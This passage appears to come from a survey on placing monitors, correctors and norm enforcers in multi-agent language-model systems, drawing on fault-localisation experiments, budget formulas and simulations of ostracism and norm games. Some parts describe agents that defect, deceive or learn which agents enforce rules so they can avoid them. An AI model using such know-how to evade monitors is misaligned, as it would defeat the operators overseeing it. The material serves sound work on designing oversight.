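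Zhang and colleagues tested the placement on logs from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and run commands. Monitoring the selected 10% of stages located faults as accurately as monitoring all of them. However, even monitoring every stage identified the right one in only 39% of failures, compared with 31% for GPT-5.5 when it read the whole log at once and the 14% that would be expected from random guessing. On logs of a single agent making a chain of tool calls, the method needed to monitor a larger share of the stages, so an operator can't assume that 10% is enough.

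On Magentic-One, hiding the web-browsing agent's outputs reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. But in another set of logs from teams of five agents, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved the diagnosis, because their outputs obscured signs of faults elsewhere.

In the fitted model of Magentic-One, the influence of a stage's input on later failures also fell with distance, from an average of about 0.40 for a failure in the next stage to 0.13 for one four stages later. A monitor placed late in the workflow may therefore detect little sign of an early fault, although the decline was less regular for the tool-calling agent.

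The method takes little compute. On the tool-calling logs, fitting the model took about 11 seconds and analysing a run took 0.02 seconds, with no calls to a large language model. Most of the work is defining the stages and measurements. The equations also assume that effects are proportional to their causes and add together, which may not fit agents that sometimes ignore an error and sometimes build on it.

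Zhang and colleagues say that no dedicated benchmark exists for placing monitors in multi-agent systems on a limited budget. Researchers therefore test each method on their own tasks with their own measures. Readers can't tell which method is better by comparing the 10% of stages in this test with the 10% of links in the customer-service test.

### How many correctors to buy and where to put them

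Stronger models usually cost more to run, so correctors vary in price. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) examines how an operator should divide a fixed budget among them. It extends the mathematical model of correctors in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, in which all correctors cost the same.

In the model, each agent's belief is a number that moves towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs. A pull of strength κ also draws every agent towards the truth, while faults push some agents away from it. A corrector attached to agent i adds a further pull towards the truth, of strength wᵢ. The following table of numbers, or matrix, describes the whole system:

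M = L + κI + W

L has each agent's degree on its diagonal and −1 in the entries for each pair of linked agents. I is the identity matrix, and W has the correctors' strengths on its diagonal. If g lists the faults, the agents' errors settle at M⁻¹g. Each entry rⱼᵢ of M⁻¹ is the error agent j settles at when a fault pushes agent i by one unit. Itkin measures the system's overall error by H, the sum of the diagonal entries rᵢᵢ.

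Adding a corrector at agent i changes a single entry of M. A standard formula for updating an inverse, the Sherman–Morrison identity, shows what this does to M⁻¹:

new M⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − wᵢ (column i of M⁻¹)(row i of M⁻¹) / (1 + wᵢrᵢᵢ)

Summing the diagonal entries on both sides gives the reduction in H:

Δᵢ = wᵢ Σⱼ rⱼᵢ² / (1 + wᵢrᵢᵢ)

The sum is large if errors at agent i spread widely, so Δᵢ measures the agent's centrality. Dividing Δᵢ by the corrector's cost cᵢ gives centrality per dollar. The operator buys the corrector with the highest Δᵢ/cᵢ, recalculates M⁻¹ and repeats until the budget runs out.

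Take an orchestrator with four workers and a corrector of strength 1. The table shows how much it reduces H:

| Pull towards the truth (κ) | Corrector at the orchestrator | Corrector at one worker |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 6.35 | 5.59 |
| **0.5** | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The orchestrator is the best position when the pull is weak, because errors travel through it to everyone. When the pull is stronger, errors stay closer to where they began, and a worker becomes the better choice because it has only one neighbour to dilute its own error. Even with κ at 0.1, where the orchestrator has a 14% advantage, a worker is better value if a corrector at the orchestrator costs over 14% more, for instance because it has more messages to read.

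Itkin proves that a version of this rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible reduction in H for the same budget. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Influence runs both ways on every link, with equal strength.
- The aim is to reduce the average error, not the worst case.
- Correctors attach to agents, not links, and each has a fixed positive strength.
- The total cost is the sum of the correctors' costs.
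- The operator tries every starting set of up to three correctors, extends each set by centrality per dollar, and keeps the best result.

The condition on two-way influence excludes many workflows. In a chain where work only moves forward, an operator can still calculate centrality per dollar, but the proof does not apply.

The number of correctors to buy depends on how strength grows with cost. In the model, many modest correctors work better in a fully connected team if each extra dollar buys less additional strength than the last. A few strong ones are better only if strength rises very steeply with cost. To see which case applies, Itkin gave language models of different sizes some evidence and two candidate answers, and measured the probability they assigned to the right one, where chance would be 0.5.

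On factual questions, the Qwen3 models' accuracy rose from 0.86 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 at 1.7 billion, then levelled off near 0.95. The Gemma 4 models levelled off at about the same point. An operator checking facts should therefore buy several small correctors. When predicting a program's output, models up to 1.7 billion parameters did no better than chance, and accuracy reached 0.72 only at 14 billion, so small correctors would be a waste of money for that task. These results use size as a stand-in for price and accuracy for a corrector's pull.

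Itkin also tested placement on real language models, with 25 small agents in a network with a few hubs. Six agents always supported a false answer, and the others had no evidence except their neighbours' votes. When correctors always gave the right answer, it took about 1.7 of them at the highest-degree agents for the truth to win half the time, compared with about 7 placed at random. When a larger model had to work out the answers, and was right 89% of the time, the numbers rose to 3.8 and 10.

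The tests with real models placed correctors by degree. They support favouring hubs in this kind of vote, but they didn't evaluate placement by centrality per dollar, which outperformed degree and random placement only in a simulation. The larger model also tended to fail on the same hard questions wherever it was placed, which is another reason to mix different models.

When agents had only votes to rely on, the correct answer won 75 percentage points more often with correctors at the hubs than with correctors placed at random. This difference fell to zero as Itkin gave the agents more evidence about the question.

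### When to rely on graph shape and when to probe

Graph shape is enough for choosing checkpoints when agents mostly repeat what their neighbours tell them. In the voting test, placing correctors by link count cut the number needed by about three quarters, and probing could have added little. Shape also helps an operator choose a layout before there is a system to probe.

Neither approach helps much if every agent can check the facts for itself, as the software-engineering team and the agents with full evidence show. The operator can then put its few checks wherever they are cheapest and spend the rest of the budget on better detectors or on instructions to challenge mistakes.

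Probing is most useful when each agent holds information that the others lack. In customer service, graph features alone barely did better than chance, while adding probes doubled the share of harmful interventions captured.

Whether probing the links is worth the compute depends on how long the workflow stays the same. Suppose a workflow has ten links, with one message per link, and the operator tests it on 20 sample tasks. The normal runs and the two probes of each link come to 420 runs, or about 4,200 model calls. If the operator would otherwise check all ten messages, monitoring only the top two saves eight calls per task, which makes up for the probes after about 525 tasks. It takes more tasks if the detector uses less compute than a model call. Probing will easily save compute overall in a workflow that handles thousands of similar requests, but not in one that changes its agents for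 every task.

Before paying for the full set of probes, an operator can mask each link on five tasks, which takes about 50 runs. If the results hardly change, the agents are probably getting the same information elsewhere, and a detailed ranking is unlikely to be worth the money. If masking one or two links ruins the results, the first checkpoints should go on those links. The operator should repeat the test after changing a model, an agent's role or the information an agent can see, because any of these changes can affect which messages the team depends on, even if the map stays the same.

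## Placing enforcers so that agents follow a norm

A monitor only has to see violations and report them. An enforcer also has to make violations a bad choice for the agents that commit them, and its ability to do so depends on whom it meets and whom it can inform. In the twelve-agent network, L exchanges messages only with K. But suppose agent I cheats L in a deal that H and K relay, and L tells both of them. H is agent I's only neighbour, so H can then cut agent I off from the whole network.

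### Ostracism step by step

Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, modelled this kind of ostracism. Their model has no central authority. Agents depend on one another for introductions, and a violator loses access when enough of them refuse to help it. An interaction and its aftermath take five steps:

1. **Search.** An agent asks a neighbour for possible partners. The neighbour names some or all of its own neighbours, and the agent can question those in turn until it chooses a partner, possibly several links away.
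2. **Interaction.** The two partners exchange encrypted messages through the intermediaries between them, which can't read what they relay.
3. **Detection.** Each partner sees what the other did and whether it broke the norm.
4. **Gossip.** The victim can send the decrypted message to the intermediaries. Each of them encrypts it again with the recipient's public key and checks that the result matches what it relayed earlier.
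5. **Blocking.** Agents that know about the violation can refuse to deal with the violator or to help it find partners.

Invented accusations fail the check in step 4, so this design avoids the false reports that got compliant agents removed from Ye and Steinhardt's advertising platform. The check also limits how far a report can spread, because agents outside the path never handled the original message and have nothing to compare the report with.

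An enforcer in this model can respond to violations in four ways:

- **Avoiding:** it refuses to interact with a known violator.
- **Blocking:** it gives a known violator no introductions.
- **Protecting:** it never introduces a known violator to anyone else.
- **Informing:** when it is the victim, it tells the intermediaries.

### An upper bound on violations

If all n agents avoid known violators and do nothing else, each pair of agents can have at most one interaction in which somebody breaks the norm. The total can't exceed the number of pairs:

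n(n − 1) / 2

If all agents respond in all four ways, the limit depends on the links instead. An agent can break the norm at most once through each of its neighbours, because that neighbour finds out, either as the victim or from the victim's report, and then closes the route. Adding up every agent's degree gives the new bound:

Σᵢ kᵢ = 2 × the number of links

In the twelve-agent network, the first bound is 66 violations and the second is 30. If B is the only violator and the others only avoid it, B can cheat each of the 11 others once. If they respond in all four ways, B can cheat five times, once through each neighbour. L has only one neighbour, so it could cheat only once if it were the sole violator. Agents with more neighbours can therefore do more harm before the network shuts them out.

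The lower bound depends on both victims informing other agents and agents blocking the violator. If victims don't inform, a clever violator starts with distant agents, and the intermediaries keep relaying for it because they never learn what it did. If victims inform but nobody blocks, the violator keeps using intermediaries that already know what it did.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues apply the bounds to a forum of 100 agents with 500 links, so that each agent has ten neighbours on average:

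| | All enforcers only avoid | All enforcers respond in all four ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Any agent may break the norm** | 4,950 | 1,000 |
| **Ten violators against 90 honest enforcers** | 900 | About 90 |

The first figure follows from their theorem. Their example gives 9,900, which counts every pair twice. The figure of about 90 is based on the assumptions that each violator has nine honest neighbours and that violators can't relay through one another to reach more victims.

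The guarantee also requires that any agent can tell objectively whether a message breaks the norm, as with a limit on file size. The links must stay fixed, since every new link gives a violator another chance to break the norm. News of a violation must arrive before the violator uses the same route again.

The hardest condition to meet is that the enforcers form a connected group and all use the full set of responses. If some honest agents don't enforce, the bound covers only violations against those that do. Suppose K ignores violations while everyone else in the twelve-agent network enforces. L can then cheat K any number of times and also use K to reach H.

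### How the share of enforcers and the network's shape changed the result

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran more than 550,000 simulations with 10 to 200 agents to see what happens when only some agents enforce a norm. Enforcers and violators each made up 10% to 50% of the agents. The rest followed the norm but helped and interacted with everyone. The researchers measured the share of each violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation.

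This share fell by 8.8 percentage points when enforcers rose from 10% to 30% of the population, and by another 9.0 points when they rose to 50%. Over this range, each additional enforcer reduced the share by about the same amount.

Trees had the most violations, 13.4 points more than random networks. Scale-free networks and small-world networks, in which most links are local but a few reach across the network, did nearly as well as random ones, and all three were within 0.7 points of each other.

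The result for trees surprised the researchers, because trees had done best in their earlier work. The violators in that work did not use what they learned from gossip. In the new simulations, some violators noted which agents had reported violations and avoided them afterwards. A tree has only one path between any two agents, so agents near the centre relay a lot of traffic and hear many reports. A violator there can find out which agents are enforcers.

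Across all simulations, protecting lowered violations by 7.4 points, blocking by 3.1 and informing by only 0.3. When the simulation had fewer rounds than agents, informing lowered violations by 1.2 points because enforcers quickly learned whom to block. When it had more rounds than agents, informing raised violations by 0.4 points because violators had time to identify the enforcers. The researchers suggest limiting reports to trusted agents or to the early rounds.

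The experiments assigned agents to positions at random, so these results compare whole networks and don't show which position is best for an enforcer. The paper does recommend that an operator who controls every relaying agent in a tree make all of them enforcers with the full set of responses, so that a violator at the edge has no route that avoids an enforcer. If the operator can't control them all, it should avoid trees.

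Even a strict enforcer may not isolate a violator completely. *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006), an earlier paper on the same mechanism, found that complete ostracism was not always possible, although the number of victims fell substantially.

### When an enforcer sits on the only path

Blocking can also harm agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose G is an enforcer in the twelve-agent network and H breaks the norm. If G stops introducing H to others, agents A to F lose all access to I, J, K and L, so 24 pairs of honest agents can no longer reach each other.

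Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues point out that a violator in such a position can threaten to split the network if anyone sanctions it. They propose adding links. A link between G and K would reconnect K and L, but I and J would still need a route around H. Before giving an enforcer the power to block, an operator should therefore check which honest agents a block would cut off from each other. If those agents have no other route, a fine or a temporary limit on the violator's own messages may do less damage than a refusal to relay.

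### Enforcers have to be close to the agents they deter

The ostracism model treats the agents' behaviour as fixed and counts the violations that enforcers fail to prevent. In network versions of Axelrod's norms game, agents instead change their behaviour based on the payoffs they receive.

Sobkowicz simulated 2,000 agents with about 5 to 20 neighbours each. Only neighbours can catch a violator, and the first one to do so imposes the whole penalty P. If each of N neighbours catches and punishes a violation with probability v, the expected penalty, which he calls the effective deterrent, is:

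P × [1 − (1 − v)ᴺ]

An agent gains by breaking the norm whenever the benefit of doing so exceeds this amount. The table below uses a penalty of 20 and neighbours that each catch 20% of violations. The last column adds a dedicated enforcer that catches 80%.

| Neighbours | Expected penalty | With a dedicated enforcer added |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 7.2 | 17.4 |
| **5** | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| **20** | 19.8 | 20.0 |

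If a violation is worth 15, the agents with two or five neighbours gain from committing it. Adding an enforcer next to either of them removes that gain, while the agent with twenty neighbours already has enough reason to comply. An enforcer that can sanction only a few agents may therefore prevent more violations next to poorly watched agents than next to a hub. This reasoning doesn't apply if the enforcer can replace the hub and sanction all of its neighbours.

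The formula also helps explain why Sobkowicz found local pockets of violators even when the penalty was well above the benefit. Agents in these pockets had too few vigilant neighbours, although there was plenty of enforcement in the population overall. The number of neighbours mattered much more than the type of network. Results were very similar for rings, random networks and small-world networks, but he didn't test a scale-free network.

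Enforcement was weaker when several neighbours had to act together. In networks with about five neighbours per agent, violations became common at a smaller benefit from violating the norm when a sanction needed two or three willing punishers. An operator that wants several enforcers to confirm a sanction, for instance to prevent abuse, has to place them close enough to observe the same agents.

In one version of the simulation, agents that caught a violator shared part of its fine. All but the smallest shares made both punishment and violations more common, because the best strategy was to break the norm and collect part of other violators' fines. An operator can avoid this incentive by using enforcers that take no part in the work and gain nothing from breaking the norm.

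### Guards that always punish

An operator can also add agents whose willingness to punish never changes. Rybak, Dydejczyk and Kułakowski tested such "guards" in *The norm game on a model network* (2018), using a random network of 4,000 agents with an average of five potential punishers each.

Ordinary agents started with random tendencies to break the norm, and the less likely they were to break it, the more likely they were to punish. The simulation then repeated these steps:

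1. It picks an agent, which breaks the norm with a probability equal to its boldness. If it does, its boldness rises to 1 and it loses its willingness to punish.
2. Its neighbours decide one by one whether to punish it. A neighbour that declines becomes a violator too, with a boldness of 1.
3. If a neighbour punishes, the violator's boldness falls by a fraction β, and the punisher's willingness to punish again falls by a fraction γ.

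Only one neighbour can punish each violation. The fraction β is the severity of the punishment, and γ is how much the punisher loses by imposing it. Together they determine whether everyone or nobody ends up breaking the norm. For any given β, the outcome changes abruptly at a critical value of γ. Agents keep punishing and the norm holds only if γ is below that value.

Rybak and colleagues then gave fixed roles to some randomly placed agents. Guards always punished and never broke the norm, while "sinners" always broke it and never punished. Making 5% of the agents sinners had no visible effect on the threshold. Making half as many agents guards, about 100, raised the critical cost, so the norm survived in conditions where it had previously collapsed.

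If guards were placed at random, only about 12% of agents would have one among their potential punishers. The guards' influence can spread further because of step 2. An agent that a guard has punished breaks the norm less often, so its other neighbours have fewer occasions to become violators themselves by declining to punish it.

With more guards, the change between the two outcomes became gradual, and the researchers could no longer locate a threshold. So an operator can't assume that every system has a critical number of guards at which agents suddenly comply. Misconduct is also unusually contagious in the model, since a single failure to punish turns an agent into a violator. Rybak and colleagues deliberately left out the role of hubs because it could complicate the results.

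### Who notices an agent that fails to punish

Unlike guards, ordinary agents need an incentive to punish violations. Axelrod's solution was to punish agents that let violations pass. For networks, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, assumed that an agent can punish a bystander only if it is linked to both the bystander and the violator, so the three agents must form a triangle.

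In the twelve-agent network, A, B and C form a triangle. If A breaks the norm and B does nothing, C can see both the violation and B's failure to punish it. But if G breaks the norm, only A and H can punish it, and they aren't linked, so neither can tell whether the other failed to act. H's whole group contains no triangles, so metanorms can't work there.

Galán and colleagues simulated 50 agents on 6,000 networks and measured how much time each population spent with the norm in force. Populations nearly always had either few violations and frequent punishment or many violations and rare punishment. The norm was in force for more of the time when there were more triangles per agent, but for less of the time when average degree rose and the number of triangles stayed the same. This is probably because each new link exposes an agent to another violator, and punishing that violator lowers the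 agent's own payoff, while a third agent can see a failure to punish only if the three form a triangle.

Some sparse networks did better than this rule predicted. The researchers think small, dense clusters in these networks may have established the norm locally and helped it spread. If so, an operator who relies on ordinary agents to punish violations might do better to start enforcement in a dense cluster, but the researchers didn't test where to start.

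*Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reports compatible results for agents that adjust their behaviour by learning. The first simulations placed 51 agents on a ring. With one neighbour on each side, agents rarely broke the norm but also rarely punished, so the situation was unstable. With two on each side, violations almost stopped, and punishment became more reliable as the neighbourhoods grew. A ring with one neighbour on each side has no triangles, and as neighbourhoods widen, the number of triangles grows faster than the number of links. Increasing the population to 1,001 agents while keeping neighbourhoods the same size made no difference.

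Replacing local links with random ones made agents less willing to punish. This rewiring breaks up triangles, so the result fits Galán and colleagues' findings. The result seems to conflict with Sobkowicz, who found little difference between types of network, but triangles don't matter in his model because neighbours can penalise an agent for a general lack of vigilance without having seen the violation it ignored.

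An operator may be able to get the same effect by recording which agents saw each violation and which responded. A dedicated monitor with this record can identify agents that fail to punish violations, even around G, where no working agent can do this.

### Why hubs stopped punishing

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the norm did not take hold in scale-free networks. They ran their model on 1,000 networks, each with 1,000 agents. Five agents in each network were hubs, while most of the others had two to four links. After a million time steps, both boldness and the willingness to punish were still near the middle of their range.

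The hubs learned to obey because they had so many neighbours that a violation brought many punishments. But hubs also saw many violations, and they lost 2 points each time they punished one. A hub that punishes 50 neighbours once each loses 100 points, while an agent with three neighbours loses only 6 by punishing them all once. Hubs therefore became less willing to punish. Other agents then punished them for their inaction, which made them more willing again, and the cycle repeated.

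Agents with few links had little reason to change. In this model, an agent adjusts its behaviour only if it scores below the average of its neighbours. Most agents with few links had a hub as a neighbour, and the hub's heavy losses lowered that average.

Mahmoud and colleagues solved the problem by changing how agents learn, and violations disappeared. An operator could also relieve the hubs of the burden by assigning their share of enforcement to dedicated enforcers, or program the hubs to punish violations regardless of the burden. An enforcer at a hub still needs enough computing time to handle every case it sees, or it may start to let violations pass.

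### Spreading a convention by example

Some rules, called conventions, need no punishment because agents want to follow them as long as the others do. Examples are driving on the same side of the road and using the same message format. To establish a convention, an operator can insert fixed-strategy agents, which always choose the same action whatever their neighbours do.

Yang and colleagues tested this in simulations of such coordination games. As they added more fixed-strategy agents, the population became more likely to settle on the action those agents used. The population also agreed faster when they placed these agents at the positions ranked highest by degree, betweenness, closeness or eigenvector centrality than when they placed them at random, whichever of the four measures they used.

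The four measures performed about equally well in the scale-free network because they selected almost the same agents. The correlation between their scores was about 0.9. A hub with links throughout such a network is close to most other agents and lies on many of the shortest paths between them, so it tends to score high on every measure. The result supports placing examples at central agents, but it can't show which measure of centrality is best. The measures differ more in a network like the twelve-agent one.

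In Lopez's road simulation, fixed agents with high centrality spread a new rule fastest, but the simulation's design favoured them. Each agent followed a weighted vote of its neighbours, and a neighbour's weight was proportional to its centrality. Real agents may not give well-connected neighbours more weight, so the size of the benefit may differ outside the simulation. In another of his tests, the population agreed sooner when some of the fixed agents played twice with everyone they met. More frequent contact can thus increase an agent's influence without changing its position.

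In simulations by Yang and colleagues, changing an established convention generally took more fixed-strategy agents than influencing a new one, and it failed when agents had many actions to choose from. In one simulation, 100 agents had agreed on one action by about the 190th step. The researchers then replaced the 20 agents that had the highest eigenvector scores with fixed-strategy agents that used a different action. The rest had switched to that action by about the 450th step.

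Separate groups can also settle on different conventions, as two groups of 100 agents sometimes did when they interacted with each other less than 20% of the time. An operator with loosely connected groups should therefore probably put examples in each group, even if all the highest-ranked agents are in one.

### Why a good example may not be enough

These simulations don't show that punishment works best from hubs, because agents have no reason to break a convention that their neighbours follow. In the road game, an agent gains 1 point if it chooses the same side as its partner and loses 1 otherwise. If 80% of its partners drive on the right, it can expect 0.6 points from driving on the right and −0.6 from driving on the left. Once a few central agents have persuaded enough of their neighbours, the remaining agents score more by following the convention, even if nobody punishes them for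 breaking it.

By contrast, agents need a penalty to make them follow a norm when they would gain by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma between advertisers, an agent gains 2 points by exaggerating when its rival is honest. An honest hub doesn't remove this gain, however many agents see the hub. An enforcer has to make the expected penalty greater than the gain. If it catches half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 4 points.

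Enforcing a norm also takes more work than following a fixed strategy. A fixed-strategy agent at a hub can influence hundreds of neighbours just by doing its normal work, while an enforcer there has to investigate and sanction each violator separately. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show how much this difference can matter. They cite work by Franks and others in which scale-free networks made it easier for a few agents to establish a convention, but the norm in their own study, which took effort to enforce, failed in such networks until they changed how agents learn.

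Before choosing where to place enforcers, an operator can ask whether an agent would gain by being the only one to break the rule. An agent usually gains nothing by abandoning a shared message format alone, so a few central agents that use the format may be enough. With a ban on deceptive claims, a lone violator often does gain, so the operator needs to work out the expected penalty for each agent, starting with those that have the most to gain and the fewest vigilant neighbours.

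## How many enforcers to place, and whether hubs are the best positions

Sobkowicz's formula shows whether the agents next to an enforcer still gain by breaking a norm, but not how many enforcers a whole network needs, because agents also learn from one another. If an enforcer makes one agent better off being honest, others that never meet the enforcer may copy that agent.

### Agents that copy successful neighbours

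Evolutionary game theory models this kind of learning. On a network, each agent plays a game with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. From time to time, an agent compares itself with a neighbour and may adopt that neighbour's strategy. In a common version, the probability of copying is:

1 / (1 + e^(−w × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)))

The number w sets how much payoffs matter. When w is 0, the agent copies half of the time, whatever the neighbour earns. When w is large, it copies almost every neighbour that earns more and almost none that earns less.

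A model based on imitation can fit AI agents that don't imitate each other, because their users can select which agents to use. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model users' choice of agents as cultural evolution, in which successful agents spread. They found a significant risk that the population settles into a state that is bad for everyone, particularly in large populations and when cooperation brings less benefit.

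The calculations below use a simple prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. An agent that cooperates loses c for each neighbour, and the neighbour gains b. Let c be 2 and b be 7. Two cooperators gain 5 each, and two defectors gain nothing. If only one cooperates, it loses 2 and the defector gains 7.

### Why hubs can spread either behaviour

A hub plays with many neighbours, so it can collect far more points than they do. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, half of which cooperate at first. Each neighbour has three links, so none can earn more than 21 points.

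| | Hub's payoff at first | Hub's payoff once all neighbours copy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hub cooperates** | 30 | 100 |
| **Hub defects** | 70 | 0 |

At first the hub earns more than any of its neighbours in both cases, so they tend to copy it. When they copy a cooperating hub, its income rises and they become even more likely to copy it, which deCurto and deZarza call hub-mediated reinforcement. When they copy a defecting hub, its income collapses. If the hub can change its strategy, it will probably start to copy a neighbour that does better. But a compromised hub with fixed instructions will go on defecting, and any neighbour that returns to cooperating loses 2 points while the hub gains 7.

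The hub's advantage depends on agents comparing total points. Per neighbour, the cooperating hub earns only 1.5 points at first, while a defector with three links, two of them to cooperators, earns 4.7. Hubs are therefore likely to be weaker examples where agents or users compare average results.

Networks of language-model agents can also develop unplanned hubs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents choose their own collaborators. Agents that were already prominent became increasingly likely to attract new links.

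### The smallest share of enforcers that favours cooperation

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) calculates how many enforcers a network needs when they are placed at random. In its main model, every position has the same number of neighbours, k. Ordinary agents either cooperate or defect. At each step, one ordinary agent copies the strategy of an ordinary neighbour, and successful neighbours are more likely to be copied.

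The remaining positions hold embedded agents, which never change and which nobody copies. Fu and colleagues compare two kinds:

- **Reciprocating agents** cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A cooperator earns b − c from each of them and a defector earns nothing. They are enforcers whose only sanction is to withhold cooperation.
- **Neutral agents** give every neighbour a payoff of zero, whatever it does.

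To define the cooperation level, the researchers start from two probabilities. One cooperator among ordinary agents that all defect has a probability ρ_C of eventually converting everyone, and one defector among cooperators has a probability ρ_D. The cooperation level is:

λ = ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D)

In this model, agents rarely change strategy except by copying another agent, so at any given time either nearly all ordinary agents cooperate or nearly all defect. A level of 60% means they spend 60% of the time cooperating. Cooperation is favoured when λ is above 50%.

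Without embedded agents, this requires b/c to be greater than k in a large network. Cooperators survive by forming clusters in which they help each other, and with more neighbours per agent, less of a cooperator's help comes back to it. If b/c is too small, the share of reciprocating agents has to exceed:

p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1)

With k = 4 and c/b = 2/7, this is (8/7 − 1)/3 = 1/21, or about 4.8%. For neutral agents, the formula has an extra c/b in the denominator:

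p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1))

The same example now gives 1/6, or 16.7%. Agents that do nothing can help because each one fills a place where a defector could have exploited a cooperator, which has the same effect as giving the ordinary agents fewer neighbours. When a sixth of the positions are neutral, the threshold for b/c falls from 4 to 3.5, which is the ratio in this example.

The threshold rises quickly in denser networks. With c/b still at 2/7, the formulas give:

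| Neighbours per agent | Reciprocating agents needed | Neutral agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0% | 0% |
| **4** | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| **6** | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| **10** | 20.6% | 72.2% |

An operator can therefore reduce the number of enforcers it needs by removing links that the work doesn't require.

Both formulas are special cases of a more general one. If Δ is the difference between what a cooperator and a defector earn from an embedded agent, the threshold in the donation game is:

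p* = (kc − b) / ((k − 1)(Δ + c))

Stronger sanctions increase Δ. Reciprocating agents have a Δ of 5 in the example, and if they also fined defectors 5 points, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to 2.8%. Mistakes reduce Δ because enforcers sometimes defect against cooperators and help defectors. If an enforcer misjudges 15% of each group, Δ falls to 2.9 and the threshold rises to 6.8%. At an error rate of about 36%, Δ reaches zero and enforcers work no better than neutral agents. An operator can use these calculations to compare the cost of making enforcers more accurate with the cost of adding more of them.

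### Why cooperation peaks and then falls

Passing the threshold only brings the cooperation level above 50%. Fu and colleagues found that more embedded agents raise it further up to a point, after which it declines. Their approximation for the whole curve, written for the donation game, is:

λ ≈ 1/2 + βN × Q × [k(1 − p) + p] × [b − kc + (Δ + c)(k − 1)p] / (4(k − 1))

N is the number of positions, p is the share that hold embedded agents, and β measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. Q is the average of 1 − 1/m over agents with at least one ordinary neighbour, where m is the number of ordinary neighbours an agent has.

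The last bracket grows with p because embedded agents raise the payoff from cooperating. Q shrinks because embedded agents leave fewer ordinary neighbours to learn from, and an agent needs at least two to learn which strategy has the higher payoff. An agent with only one (m = 1) copies that neighbour regardless of payoffs, so 1 − 1/m is zero. As embedded agents fill the network, payoffs matter less and less, and λ returns to 50%.

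Fu and colleagues ran simulations with 800 positions, k = 4, c/b = 2/7 and β = 0.002, scaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 point. Their formula gives these cooperation levels for the same settings:

| Share of embedded agents | Reciprocating | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 42% | 42% |
| **10%** | 58% | 47% |
| **20%** | 69% | 51% |
| **30%** | 76% | 54% |
| **40%** | 78% | 55% |
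| **50%** | 77% | 56% |
| **60%** | 73% | 55% |
| **80%** | 61% | 53% |

The simulations also peaked when embedded agents held 40% to 50% of the positions, and the peak came at a smaller share for reciprocating agents than for neutral ones. Above 50%, the formula becomes less accurate because too few ordinary agents remain.

An operator should usually stop adding enforcers well before the peak. The first 10% of reciprocating agents add 16 percentage points to the cooperation level, while going from 30% to 40% adds less than 3. Enforcers may also take positions that working agents would otherwise fill. Multiplying the cooperation level by the share of ordinary agents gives the share of all positions that hold a cooperating working agent. By that measure, the best share of enforcers is about 20%, unless the enforcers do useful work themselves.

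Embedded agents can also reduce cooperation. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) simulates bots that treat cooperators and defectors alike. In some conditions, bots surrounded clusters of cooperators and lowered the cooperators' payoffs, which let defectors invade. But bots inside clusters of defectors sometimes helped cooperation spread to everyone.

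The decline in Fu and colleagues' model occurs because embedded agents separate ordinary agents that could have learned from each other. Enforcers that watch existing agents without replacing any of their neighbours shouldn't block learning this way, though they still cost money.

### Assumptions behind the threshold

Random placement is only one of the assumptions behind these figures. The formulas also require that:

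- all positions have the same number of neighbours, so the network has no hubs.
- payoffs have only a weak influence on whom an agent copies.
- the population is large, and agents rarely change strategy without copying.
- embedded agents serve only as partners, and ordinary agents don't imitate them.

Fu and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions in further simulations. In one set, they used language models to control the embedded agents and placed them either at random or at hubs, in networks where some agents had more links than others. Some embedded agents punished slowly and forgave quickly, some punished harshly for a limited time, and others always cooperated. The researchers report that cooperation again required a minimum share of embedded agents and peaked at an optimal share, and that both shares depended on how strictly these agents policed their neighbours. They call the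 choice of positions "highly nontrivial" and leave it as an open problem.

The twelve-agent network suggests why placing enforcers at hubs might reduce the number needed. If every agent in a network has the same number of links and 10% of agents are enforcers, then on average 10% of an agent's neighbours are enforcers. When agents have different numbers of links, the average depends on where the enforcers are. In the twelve-agent network, a single enforcer at a random position makes up an average of 9% of each other agent's neighbours. This rises to 25% if the enforcer is at A and 27% if it is at H. H has fewer links than A, but it is the only neighbour of agents I and J. The threshold formula doesn't cover networks like this one, but the comparison suggests judging a position by the share it makes up of each neighbour's links, as well as by its own number of links.

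### Ten agents at hubs against ten at random

In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents* (2023), Guo, Shen and colleagues compared hubs with random positions. They simulated people who copy successful strategies and autonomous agents that cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever their partners do. The autonomous agents held only ten of about 10,000 positions in a scale-free network, either the ten with the most links or ten chosen at random.

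The ten agents changed the behaviour of the whole population when placed at the hubs, but had almost no effect at random positions. With the agents at the hubs, people cooperated more when the agents did. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a slight change in how often the agents cooperated could raise overall cooperation significantly. Agents at hubs also had a strong effect in the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the highest payoff if the partner cooperates too.

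These agents are closer to the fixed-strategy agents that spread conventions than to enforcers. They don't punish anyone or respond to anything, so the experiment measures how their example influences others. It's good evidence that position matters when there are few of these agents, but it can't show how much more effective a sanction is when an agent at a hub imposes it.

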